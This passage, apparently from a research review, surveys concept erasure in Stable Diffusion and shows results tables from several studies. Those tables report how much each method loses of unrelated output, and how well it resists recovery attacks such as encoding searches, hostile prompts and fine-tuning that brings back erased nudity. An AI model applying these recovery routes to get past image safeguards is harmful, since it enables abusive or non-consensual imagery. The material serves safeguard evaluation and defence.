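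- a picture of the concept with part of it hidden, which the model has to fill in;
- a picture that the unedited model has begun and the erased model has to finish;
- extra randomness while the picture forms.

They applied these to seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The targets were ten objects, including churches, golf balls and garbage trucks, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They did not test nudity or real people. Four of the methods came up earlier in the case for erasure: Unified Concept Editing, the two versions of ESD, and STEREO, which trains against attempts to revive the concept. RECE repeats a direct edit to catch encodings that the previous round missed. Gradient ascent runs training backwards, making pictures of the concept less likely. Task Vector trains a model to draw the concept better, then applies the opposite change to the weights.

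The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and how often it recognised unrelated things the model was supposed to keep.

| Method | Plain prompts | Search for an encoding | Search for a prompt | Finishing a begun picture | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
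| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to work on plain prompts. After a search for an encoding that brings the target back, it reappears in 71.2% of pictures from the model edited with Unified Concept Editing and in 0.6% of those from the gradient-ascent model. Gandikota, who led the work on both ESD and Unified Concept Editing, also co-wrote the study, so a rival's hostility can't explain the poor results for those methods.

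A thorough enough encoding search might get a model to draw a church even if the concept had really been erased, because the method was designed to personalise generators by getting them to draw subjects they have no word for. That may explain part of the recovery, but it can't explain the gap between 71.2% and 0.6%, since the same kind of search was run on both models.

Having the erased model finish a picture that the unedited model began is more a diagnostic test than a threat, because anyone who can run the unedited model doesn't need the erased one. The test is still useful for STEREO, which withstood both searches, because a developer who tested it only with hostile prompts would have thought the concept was gone. STEREO's figure of 21.2% comes from pictures that the unedited model had taken a fifth of the way. When the unedited model had taken them only a tenth of the way, the figure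 was 3.2%.

Task Vector has a similar weakness. It did well against the encoding search, but when part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* was missing, the model filled the gap with a recognisable continuation. The classifier scores for this test are hard to use because they cover the whole picture, including the genuine part, and even the lowest was 61.7%.

The test with extra randomness gave rates of 30.7% for ESD-x and 1.1% for STEREO. These rates count only the best of several tries, so 30.7% is not the share of ordinary pictures that showed the concept. The encoding search was the strongest test on average, but in individual cases the fairly crude test with extra randomness brought back a church when both searches had failed.

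Lu, Kriplani and colleagues class ESD and Unified Concept Editing as methods that steer the model away from a concept, and gradient ascent as one that destroys the concept. The images generated in place of the target support this. As the erasure grew stronger, gradient ascent and Task Vector came to produce one consistent replacement, while ESD produced a variety of images. But a model that steers away can also produce a single consistent replacement, and Task Vector and STEREO behave like one type in some tests and the other type elsewhere. It is probably better to treat the two mechanisms as ends of a scale.

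### What destroying a concept costs

The methods that best resisted attempts to recover the erased concept also did the most damage to unrelated ones. With STEREO, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts 52.8% of the time, against 75.0% with Unified Concept Editing. This is probably because the weights that help a network draw churches also help it draw other buildings, so a method that destroys its ability to draw churches also affects how it draws those buildings.

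This suggests a trade-off but doesn't prove it is unavoidable. The comparison covered only seven methods, all on one model from 2022, and the amount of accuracy lost for a given gain in resistance varied a lot. Task Vector resisted the encoding search as well as STEREO did and kept 60.4% accuracy on unrelated concepts. ESD-u let the target return about half as often as RECE did, while its accuracy on unrelated concepts was only 1.3 points lower. These results shouldn't occur if resistance and damage were strictly linked.

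The experiment can't show where nudity would fall on this scale either. A model can lose golf balls without losing much else, but a naked body shares most of its shape with a clothed one. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence from tests of several methods against hostile prompts for nudity. ConceptPrune, which sets the neurons tied to a concept to zero, resisted best. The paper's own method came a little behind it, did better than ESD and Unified Concept Editing, and left the human figure intact under ordinary prompts, so removing nudity apparently doesn't require removing people. However, the paper tested resistance only with hostile prompts, which STEREO also withstood.

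### Concepts that come back by accident

All the tests so far involve somebody looking for the erased concept. People who download an open model often fine-tune it for their own purposes, and *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an erasure survives that fine-tuning when nobody is looking for the concept.

They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, fine-tuned each model on harmless pictures, and then prompted it for the erased concepts in ordinary words. The four tasks covered 100 celebrities, the film character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content, which here means hate, self-harm, violence and harassment but not nudity. Each cell gives the rate at which the unwanted concept appeared before and after fine-tuning.

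| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | – |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
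| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

(SDD has no figure for unsafe content because it left the model unable to draw anything.)

Suriyakumar and colleagues use the term *concept resurgence* for the return of erased concepts after harmless training. In the starkest example, EraseDiff removed the objects almost perfectly, but they reappeared in 99.5% of pictures after such training.

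Some of the results in the table are weaker evidence than they seem. The model treated with SalUn still drew the objects 83.1% of the time before any fine-tuning, so there was little erasure to undo. The Iron Man figures come from only five different prompts. In the celebrity task, the "harmless" training pictures showed ten other celebrities, so fine-tuning trained the model on the kind of picture that the erasure had suppressed. Fine-tuning on less related pictures, such as a company's photographs of its furniture, might bring back less of what was erased.

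Harmless training barely changed the results for Unified Concept Editing, even though its targets came back more often than any other method's in the encoding search. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues changed the input and left the weights alone, while Suriyakumar and colleagues changed the weights and used ordinary prompts. Unified Concept Editing redirects a name to something general, such as "a person", in the layers where the prompt enters the network. Evidently, harmless training doesn't disturb that redirection much, and an input that avoids the name easily bypasses it. The method was stable on unsafe content because it had left 64.9% of the pictures unsafe to begin with.

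The researchers also found erased objects in pictures when the prompt hadn't asked for them. For example, a model fine-tuned to erase cars might draw one when the prompt asked for an aeroplane. This was rare, with the highest average at 0.77% of prompts and no cases for three of the seven methods. But a busy service running such a model would soon produce many pictures that neither the operator nor the user wanted.

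### Why harmless training can undo an erasure

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for a much simpler network, one that predicts noise by multiplying the noisy picture by a single matrix. In that network, a concept is a set of directions in the space of possible pictures, and a perfect erasure leaves the matrix with no output in those directions. They then calculate how hard new training pushes the weights back into them:

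push ≥ 2 · √(1 − α) · √γ

Here α is the share of the noisy picture that comes from the original, and γ measures how much the erased directions overlap with those that the new training affects, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With α = 0.75 and an overlap of 0.04, the push is at least 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. Because the formula uses the square root of the overlap, a small overlap has a larger effect than one might expect. Portraits of different actors share skin, eyes and studio lighting, so some overlap is likely when the new pictures are of the same general kind.

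The formula doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that some resurgence is inevitable wherever there is any overlap. It defines γ as the *smallest* overlap among all the directions of the new training, so a single direction that has no overlap with the concept makes γ zero, and the formula then no longer guarantees any resurgence. Even a push in the erased directions may not restore the old picture, since the weights could move to new values instead of returning to their old ones. The argument helps explain how unrelated training can affect an erased concept, but the evidence that this happens in real generators comes from the experiments.

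### Nudity after training on pictures of a dog

Neither study tested whether an erasure of nudity survives fine-tuning. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did in *Erased but Recoverable*, and their training pictures, four photographs of a dog, really were unrelated to nudity. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, then used three popular personalisation methods to teach each erased model to draw that dog. The table gives the range across the three personalisation methods. "Hostile prompts" are prompts that a program has altered to bring nudity back.

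| Method | Ordinary prompts, before | After | Hostile prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 70–83% | 94% | 92–95% |
| ESD | 44% | 34–57% | 76% | 76–91% |
| One-dimensional adapters | 44% | 52–60% | 92% | 94–96% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 28% | 53–58% | 86% | 89–90% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 12–14% | 38% | 38–40% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 17–30% | 12% | 54–77% |
| SHACE | 2% | 2–6% | 14% | 26–32% |

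The absolute rates are higher than the rates of nudity in the usual sense, because a picture counted as a failure if NudeNet detected even a bare armpit, belly or foot. The comparison between methods is still fair, since the same rule applied to all of them.

Co-Erasing, which learns from pictures as well as words, had nearly the same scores as SHACE before the models were fine-tuned on pictures of a dog, so a developer comparing the two at release would have had no reason to prefer either. After every kind of fine-tuning, hostile prompts succeeded against Co-Erasing more than half the time.

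Unified Concept Editing did badly in this test, although the celebrities it erased had not returned in the earlier study. Its rate of nudity with ordinary prompts roughly doubled. This fits the weakness that Gandikota and colleagues had described. The method works on words, and generating nudity depends less on particular words than generating a named person does. Fine-tuning makes an erasure unreliable but doesn't always reverse it, since ESD's rate of nudity fell after one of the three kinds of training.

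Li, Xiong and colleagues propose a remedy called SHACE. The attention layers of a diffusion model consist of parallel units called heads. When the researchers fine-tuned an ordinary model in various ways, some heads kept producing much the same output. When they fine-tuned models that had undergone erasure, the output of these stable heads also tended to end up closest to the original model's. An erasure that relies on changes to those heads is therefore easy to lose.

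So SHACE measures stability first. For each head it compares the main directions of the output before fine-tuning (U₀) and after (U):

similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / r

where r is the number of directions. A score of 1 means that the head still works in the same directions and 0 that it shares none of them. A second measure, |log(m/m₀)|, records how far the average strength of the output has moved from m₀ to m, and treats a doubling and a halving as equally large changes. SHACE ranks the heads on both measures, freezes the 30 most stable ones, and makes the erasure alter only the rest.

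Freezing heads clearly helps. When the researchers erased guns instead of nudity and froze nothing, guns returned in 34% of pictures after one kind of fine-tuning, compared with 6% with SHACE. Adding the frozen heads to ESD reduced the return of guns from 24% to 10%. It is less clear that stability is the reason. Guns returned in 4% of pictures when the researchers froze 30 heads at random, and also when they froze the 30 least stable. The choice of heads mattered mainly against hostile prompts, which succeeded 16% of the time with the stable heads frozen and around 40% with the other selections. Most of that gap was there before any fine-tuning.

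ResAlign, an earlier method that simulates later fine-tuning while it erases, changed even less than SHACE did under hostile prompts, although its initial results were worse. Both remedies improve on what developers had before. All tests of SHACE used Stable Diffusion versions 1.4 to 2.0, and a developer would have to measure the heads again for each new model. Li, Xiong and colleagues accept that no method of this type, including theirs, offers a general guarantee against someone who deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept.

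### How defenders of erasure reply

Many of the worst results come from old methods, and adversarially trained erasure holds up much better. In the encoding search, the target reappeared in 6.3% of pictures with STEREO, compared with 65.9% with ESD-x. But training against one kind of attack gives limited protection against another. Xiang and colleagues point out that such methods build their resistance around prompts and encodings, and that an attack using no text can still recover erased concepts. Their own method, VisualErase, trains on pictures to close that gap. Such an erasure may still fail under fine-tuning, as Co-Erasing did, although it also learned from pictures and had excellent initial results.

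Researchers mostly accept that traces of an erased concept remain in the model. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), which introduces a new erasure method, cites earlier probes that found such traces after erasure with many previous methods.

Another reply is that a safeguard needn't be perfect, since making misuse harder stops people who are merely curious. This is reasonable, but a low success rate does less to stop people who keep trying. Suppose a model produces nudity for 2% of the prompts that request it, and harmless fine-tuning raises that to 6%. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once before the fine-tuning and a 46% chance after it.

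Resurgence weakens this reply because someone may remove the safeguard unintentionally, with no extra effort. Most of the fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.x on Civitai were not explicit. If the original had been an erased model, fine-tuning any of these versions could have accidentally weakened the erasure, and other people could then have downloaded the result.

Determined offenders do put in the effort, and they pass on the models they make. The UK Government's factsheet on child sexual abuse material, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes offenders who train ordinary image generators on abuse pictures or on the likeness of a particular child, then sell the models to others. The original developer's erasure makes no difference to the buyers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, found a web page linking to models of 128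 named victims.

Finally, defenders say it is unfair to expect erasure to be permanent when no other safeguard on open weights is. They are right that the alternatives have the same weakness, since anyone can delete a filter, and harmless fine-tuning weakens data cleaning as it does erasure. In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, fine-tuning on a set of attractive, inoffensive pictures wiped out most of a cleaned model's advantage. But a developer who says that nothing lasts in open weights can't also offer erasure as the reason the weights are safe to publish, which was the claim that made erasure so appealing in 2023.

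Erasure does make a model less likely to produce nudity for someone who uses it as published, and the better methods keep some of that benefit through ordinary changes to the model. A developer who wants to rely on this should test the model both before and after several kinds of fine-tuning, as Li, Xiong and colleagues recommend. Such testing also fits the EU's expectation that providers allow for foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". Fine-tuning an open model to draw a user's dog is certainly foreseeable, but the Regulation leaves open whether it is a significant modification.

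### The test that may be a crime

The findings above depend on researchers being able to prompt a model for an erased concept and look at the result. That's easy for guns and golf balls, and for nudity they can use invented adults. But for child sexual abuse material, the most serious case, a test that finds a weakness produces an illegal image. UK law makes it a crime to create or possess such images even when they are wholly AI-generated, and a good motive doesn't automatically excuse it.

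In the UK Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office explains that the law blocks companies from testing whether a model can produce this material, or exposes them to serious legal risk if they try. The same applies to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. As a result, developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail", while offenders who ignore the law can still find those failures.

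Researchers can test substitutes, as Creţu and colleagues did when they tested data cleaning with pictures of children wearing glasses, but the results on erasure call for caution. After the same harmless fine-tuning, celebrities erased with MACE reappeared in 39.1% of pictures and objects in 3.3%. Unified Concept Editing kept celebrities out but left most of the unsafe content in. Because one method's results can vary this much between concepts, success on a harmless substitute is weak evidence that it works on a concept researchers can't test. They can also check separately whether a model draws nudity and whether it draws children, which is lawful if the nudes are of adults. It is reassuring if the model fails at either, but if it can draw both, the check doesn't show what it would do when asked to combine them.

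The European Union has dealt with part of the problem. Its new ban on AI systems that produce child abuse material allows for cases in which national law provides a "without right" defence, a term from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. The examples in Recital 13 of the Regulation include police work and the legitimate use of a system for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses) or for evaluating whether it complies with the ban.

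This keeps the AI Act from blocking such tests, but it doesn't create a defence where national criminal law has none. A laboratory with offices in two member states could find the same test lawful in one and a crime in the other. The wording also ties the testing to compliance with the ban, which fits a company checking its own product well but may not cover a university group comparing seven erasure methods on a model from 2022.

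The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test technology for prohibited material. Ministers first planned this only for child abuse material, then widened it in November 2025 to cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. According to the memorandum, the government can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees, and the regulations can make it an offence to break the conditions. Parliament must approve the regulations but not individual testers.

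The same Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator that has been made or adapted to produce child abuse images. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. People acting to prevent or investigate crime, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom have defences, which apply to possession of the generator. Any picture it produced would fall under separate, older laws, so the testing defence matters even to someone with a good reason to have the model.

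The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the generator offence did not take effect then. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, notes that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. The testing defence needs its own regulations before anyone can use it.

Permits make sense for material this harmful, since an open-ended exemption for "research" would give offenders an obvious excuse. They suit large companies and specialist charities, which can meet strict conditions and pay the fees, better than they suit open models. An open model's original developer might get a permit and test it thoroughly before release, but thousands of other people will then fine-tune it, and hardly any of them will have a permit to test their own versions. The experiments with celebrities and dogs show that the developer's results may no longer hold after fine-tuning.

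## What harmless output is lost, and how the methods compare

An erased concept that comes back is mainly a problem with open models. Damage to harmless pictures affects everyone who uses the generator. To weigh that damage against the benefit, one can calculate the price of each prevented picture, meaning the number of harmless pictures lost for every unwanted one stopped:

price = [(h₀ − h₁) / (u₀ − u₁)] · (H / U)

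For each unwanted picture a safeguard prevents, users lose [H(h₀ − h₁)] / [U(u₀ − u₁)] harmless ones. H and U are the numbers of harmless and unwanted requests, h₀ and h₁ are the shares of harmless requests that the generator draws correctly before and after the safeguard, and u₀ and u₁ are the same shares for unwanted requests. Suppose a safeguard cuts the share drawn correctly from 60% to 10% for unwanted requests and from 90% to 85% for harmless ones. If both kinds of request are equally common, users lose one harmless picture for every ten unwanted ones prevented. If harmless requests are 100 times as common, users lose ten harmless pictures for every unwanted one prevented.

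Researchers can measure the first fraction, but only providers know the second, so published tests can compare safeguards but can't show how much harmless output each one loses in practice. A filter's mistakes are at least visible as refusals, whereas someone using a model with erased concepts may just think it draws badly.

### Why erasing one thing damages its neighbours

Erasing the concept of churches from an image generator can also damage its images of other buildings, because the model uses some of the same weights to generate both. Researchers call this entanglement. Erasing nudity can likewise damage images of swimmers or patients, which show similar skin, shoulders and posture.

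To measure lost harmless output, Chen and colleagues compared the percentage of exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks that each safeguard removed with the percentage of exposed feet, armpits and bellies. For the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, the percentage removed was 12 points higher for the sexual parts than for the others. ESD-u removed both groups about equally. For SalUn, which trains on explicit pictures, the percentage was 6 points higher for feet, armpits and bellies, and Chen and colleagues think it learned to treat the whole body as nudity. However, a method that puts a naked figure in a coat also covers the belly and armpits, so their removal doesn't necessarily mean the model can no longer draw them.

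Erasing one celebrity can affect images of others who share a first name, like Bill Clinton and Bill Murray in the MACE paper, or who look similar. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) present a benchmark of 206 concepts, including 50 celebrities. After erasing each celebrity, they prompted the model for 15 others chosen at random and for the five most similar according to ChatGPT.

| Model | Random celebrities recognised | Similar celebrities recognised |
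|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| ESD | 78.1% | 68.6% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| MACE | 89.9% | 89.5% |

ESD hardly affected random celebrities but lowered scores for similar ones by almost 14 points, as expected from entanglement. MACE showed no such damage. It even appears to have improved the model's portraits of other people, an odd result that makes small differences in this table hard to trust. The test also doesn't separate people who share a name from people who look alike, so it can't show how often erasing one person harms portraits of others with the same name.

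In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested how erasing one concept affects a model's ability to draw others. They chose 25 things in five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment), erased one at a time, and generated 500 pictures of each. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, made the model worse at drawing similar dogs but had little effect on most other things. It also made the model worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells), which the original model had drawn recognisably only about 60% of the time. Erasure seems more likely to damage other concepts if the model already draws them unreliably.

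Erasing "Taylor Swift" or "nudity" also had little effect on most of the 25. But none of them is a person, so the result doesn't show whether erasure affects harmless images of people, such as swimmers.

How much harmless output is lost also depends on the replacement concept. Redirecting "English springer" to another spaniel did less damage than redirecting it to an empty prompt. Redirecting it to a synonym did the least damage but barely erased anything. By the same logic, "clothed person" should be a better replacement for nudity than the empty prompt that Unified Concept Editing uses.

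### Paying in neighbours

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured both how well concept erasure removes a target from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and how much harmless output is lost. The 33 targets were ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as Pikachu, and three kinds of NSFW content. A language model wrote about 10,000 varied prompts for each target. The researchers also generated ten pictures of each of the target's neighbours, which were the 100 dictionary words with the closest CLIP encodings.

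The "price" columns below, calculated from their results, give the number of neighbours lost per 100 unwanted pictures prevented, assuming people ask for both equally often.

| Method | Celebrity still drawn | Neighbours drawn | Price | NSFW still drawn | Neighbours drawn | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 62.8% | 48.2% | – | 64.7% | 60.9% | – |
| Ablating Concepts | 2.2% | 42.9% | 9 | 43.8% | 45.3% | 75 |
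| Safe Latent Diffusion | 1.2% | 37.8% | 17 | 33.9% | 54.1% | 22 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.1% | 37.1% | 18 | 60.3% | 57.1% | 86 |
| MACE | 0.2% | 24.1% | 38 | 34.4% | 13.3% | 157 |
| Receler | 0.8% | 23.0% | 41 | 27.2% | 32.7% | 75 |
| ESD | 8.5% | 20.4% | 51 | 34.3% | 12.4% | 160 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2% | 9.9% | 61 | 32.7% | 9.7% | 160 |

Every method loses more harmless output when suppressing NSFW content than when suppressing a celebrity, and is less effective at it. ESD suppresses more harmless neighbours than NSFW pictures. Unified Concept Editing's score of 86 for harmless loss looks moderate, but the method prevented hardly any NSFW pictures, so this score can't be the only test.

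Some of the NSFW losses may be justified. The dictionary words closest to a sexual term could easily include near-synonyms, which a good safeguard should affect. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by using neighbours that were visually similar but safe. In their test, ESD reduced the share of these neighbours that a classifier could recognise from 63.1% to 48.0%. That is still a serious loss, but much smaller than the one in the table.

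Moon and colleagues also erased Pikachu and then generated ten pictures of a banana with each model. The unedited model produced a banana in eight of them, compared with two after erasure with ESD, one with Receler, and four with MACE, with some bananas in the wrong colour. The erasure apparently affected bananas because they and Pikachu are both yellow.

### Thirteen safeguards on the same prompts

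The most detailed comparison for explicit content is *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen et al., NeurIPS 2025). It covers nine methods that change the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four that steer the model during generation. Three of those four are settings of Safe Latent Diffusion.

The researchers used four sets of prompts: all of I2P, 500 posts from 4chan, 404 prompts from the Lexica website, and 30 made by inserting unsafe phrases into a fixed template. They generated up to 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,015 per model. They then used a vision-language model to check whether each picture showed nudity, violence or horror.

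Their main measure is the erasure proportion:

EP = (N₀ − N) / N₀

The erasure proportion is (N₀ − N)/N₀, where N₀ is the number of unsafe pictures from the original model and N is the number after applying the safeguard. If 1,000 unsafe pictures fall to 300, the proportion is 70%. It is negative if the safeguard increases the number of unsafe pictures.

The table also shows the erasure proportion for prompts that an automated tool altered to bring unsafe content back, and FID (lower is better) on 10,000 ordinary captions.

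| Method | Erasure proportion | With hostile prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 91.8% | 96.1% | 33.43 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 80.2% | 73.6% | 27.72 |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.6% | 94.0% | 22.24 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 58.4% | 32.0% | 24.02 |
| MACE | 33.5% | 85.0% | 51.24 |
| ESD-u | 5.4% | 24.4% | 17.77 |

The columns for ordinary and hostile prompts describe different versions of the models, so the better results for MACE and ESD-u on hostile prompts don't show that these methods work better against them. For ordinary prompts, Chen and colleagues tried to erase nudity, violence and horror together. For hostile prompts, they tested versions that had erased one of the three at a time, which is easier.

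Safe Latent Diffusion's stricter settings worsen the FID more for each unsafe picture they remove. Going from medium to strong removes another 21.8% of the original unsafe pictures and adds 3.7 to the FID. Going from strong to maximum removes another 11.6% and adds 5.7, so each extra percentage point raises the FID about three times as much. The medium setting also does badly against hostile prompts for nudity, with an erasure proportion of only 3%.

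AdvUnlearn looks like the best compromise for a developer who needs the safeguard in the weights, since it resists hostile prompts nearly as well as the maximum setting and has a much better FID. However, its pictures follow ordinary prompts less closely than those of most other methods, a weakness that FID doesn't measure.

SalUn also damages image quality more as the amount of training data grows. When Chen and colleagues trained it on 20 pictures to erase nudity, it removed 25% of the nudity on I2P. With 200 pictures it removed 81%, and FID hardly worsened. With 1,000 it removed 97%, but FID worsened from 18.14 to 23.68. MACE removed about 65% with any of those amounts.

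The one-dimensional adapters removed 5.5% of unsafe pictures, because they act strongly only on prompts that resemble the erased words, and most of the prompts in these sets don't. The Lexica prompts also suggest that offensive wording is a poor guide to what a prompt will produce. Only 1.2% of them scored as highly toxic, yet people judged 54.4% of the resulting pictures unsafe, more than twice the share for the uniformly toxic 4chan prompts.

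### Why ESD comes last in one study and second in another

ESD-u finished last of the 13 methods in this comparison. Moon and colleagues ranked ESD second of seven at removing its targets, and the original ESD paper reported that the method removed 83% of nudity. The results below all come from I2P prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the gap.

| Study | What the researchers erased | What they counted | Reduction |
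|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | "Nudity" | Nudity | 83% |
| Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues | Nudity | Nudity | 64% |
| Chen and colleagues | "Nudity" | Nudity | 72% |
| Chen and colleagues | Four sexual keywords | Nudity | 64% |
| Chen and colleagues | Fourteen keywords | Nudity, violence or horror | 6% |
| Moon and colleagues | Three NSFW concepts, one at a time | Inappropriate content in general | 44% |

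This is partly because "unsafe" covers more than nudity. By Chen and colleagues' human labels, only 38% of the original model's unsafe I2P pictures contained nudity, so a method that removed only nudity could score at most 38%. ESD-u removes little of the other unsafe content. Even when the researchers used it to erase violence or horror separately, it removed 18% of the violence on I2P and 2% of the horror. Horror often depends on mood and lighting, which are harder to tie to a keyword than a body part is.

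That still doesn't account for a score as low as 6%. If the 14-keyword version had removed nudity as effectively as the four-keyword version did, that alone should have cut the total by roughly 16% to 24%, depending on how many nude pictures were also violent or frightening. So erasing many things at once probably weakened the erasure of each. The researchers used the settings recommended in the original papers instead of tuning each method for each target, and they trained ESD-u for 1,000 steps in every case. They suspect that methods that retrain the model are particularly sensitive to such settings.

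Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) found in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that erasing related concepts one after another removed the target more effectively than erasing them all at once.

The same combination also worsened MACE's FID, which was 51, compared with about 21 when it was trained on nudity alone. Results also differ between detectors. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, while a vision-language model answers a question about the whole picture, so they can classify a painting or a badly drawn figure differently.

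A ranking therefore applies only to a particular target, detector and set of settings. The 5.4% would mislead a developer who wants to remove only nudity, and the 83% would mislead one who also wants to remove violence and horror. An average rank can be just as misleading. Unified Concept Editing has the best one in the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, mainly because it preserves so much of the content it wasn't meant to remove, but it removed almost none of the NSFW content.

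### Cats, tigers and red buses

Most of the detailed work on side effects uses objects, because classifiers recognise them reliably and a picture of a tiger offends nobody.

In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), Amara, Humayun and colleagues, many of them at Google, built EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts grouped by how an erased concept relates to its neighbours. A tiger looks like a cat, Cézanne's style resembles Van Gogh's, a goldfish is a kind of fish, and "sun" often appears with "moon". They erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of five methods, then generated ten pictures for each of more than ten prompts per neighbour.

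The largest loss was in artists' styles. The unedited model drew similar artists' styles recognisably 69.0% of the time, compared with 27.4% for AdvUnlearn and 22.8% for Receler, both of which train the model to resist attempts to revive the erased concept. Tests of whether erased concepts are really gone showed the same tradeoff between robustness and damage to harmless output.

EraseBench combines removal and preservation into one score:

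score = 3 / [1/(1 − a) + 1/(1 − b) + 1/s]

In this score, a is the share of pictures that still show the target, b is the share that show it when the prompt uses a synonym, and s is the share of neighbours drawn correctly. A bad result on any one of these makes the score low. The unedited model draws 85% of the neighbours but scores only 16 out of 100 for similar-looking objects, because it also draws nearly all the targets.

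Amara and colleagues also tested explicit concepts, including sexual ones. Receler scored best when neighbouring concepts looked similar to the erased one (68.5, against 63.2 for Unified Concept Editing), but Unified Concept Editing scored best when they belonged to the same broader category (62.6, against 56.3 for Receler). They conclude that many current methods are not ready for real-world use.

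Saha and colleagues tested six methods with 5,056 prompts covering 79 everyday objects in different sizes, colours and materials, such as "a small red wooden car". People were not among the objects. They report three kinds of side effect:

- **Damage to neighbours.** Erasing "red car" could turn a red bus white.
- **Evasion.** After the researchers erased a broad category such as "vehicle", members of that category such as cars still appeared in more than 80% of cases across six categories.
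- **Leaking attributes.** A model that had lost couches, asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, drew two blue potted plants. Such mix-ups increased by 17% to 26%, depending on the method.

Like the concept in the evasion result, "nudity" is a broad category, so a developer who erases only that word may leave the model able to produce nude images from more specific descriptions.

Both studies overlap with EMMA, which uses the same 79 objects as Saha and colleagues. The table shows how often the models drew objects they were supposed to keep.

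| Method | EraseBench, similar objects | Saha and colleagues, all other objects | EMMA, similar objects | EMMA, random objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 85.0% | 92.2% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 82.7% | 66.9% | 86.0% | 93.4% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 55.5% | 79.4% | 91.6% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 53.9% | 74.6% | 87.8% |

The benchmarks differ widely on how much collateral damage these three methods do. Erasing an object with MACE lowers the score for a random other object by less than 3 points in EMMA, but by almost 37 in the study by Saha and colleagues. One likely reason is that nearly all of the latter's prompts specify a size, colour or material, and an edited model may draw the combination poorly even when it can still draw the plain object. But the methods rank in the same order for collateral damage in every column, and also in the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*.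 The benchmarks agree much less on which method removes NSFW content best.

### When the person disappears

A nudity detector that passes noise as safe will also pass an empty beach when the prompt asked for a person on it. Suppose two methods are each given 100 prompts describing a person on a beach. Method A produces 90 clothed people and 10 nude ones. Method B produces 5 nude people, 50 empty beaches and 45 unrecognizable smears. B scores better if we count only images without nudity, 95 to 90, even though none of its images is usable.

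Kil and colleagues address this with a vision-language model that sorts pictures into four groups: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe, and irrelevant to the request. It would put all 95 of B's "successes" in the last group.

Moon and colleagues test whether a model still draws the other things in a prompt that mentions the target. A language model lists those things, and a vision-language model looks for each one in the picture. Averaged over celebrities, styles and intellectual property, the unedited model included 56.4% of them, Ablating Concepts 60.1% and Receler 49.7%. The researchers suspect that the unedited model did worse than some erased ones because it also had to fit the target into the picture. They left out NSFW prompts because such content tends to affect the whole scene, so the test doesn't measure the loss for those prompts, where people would most like to know it.

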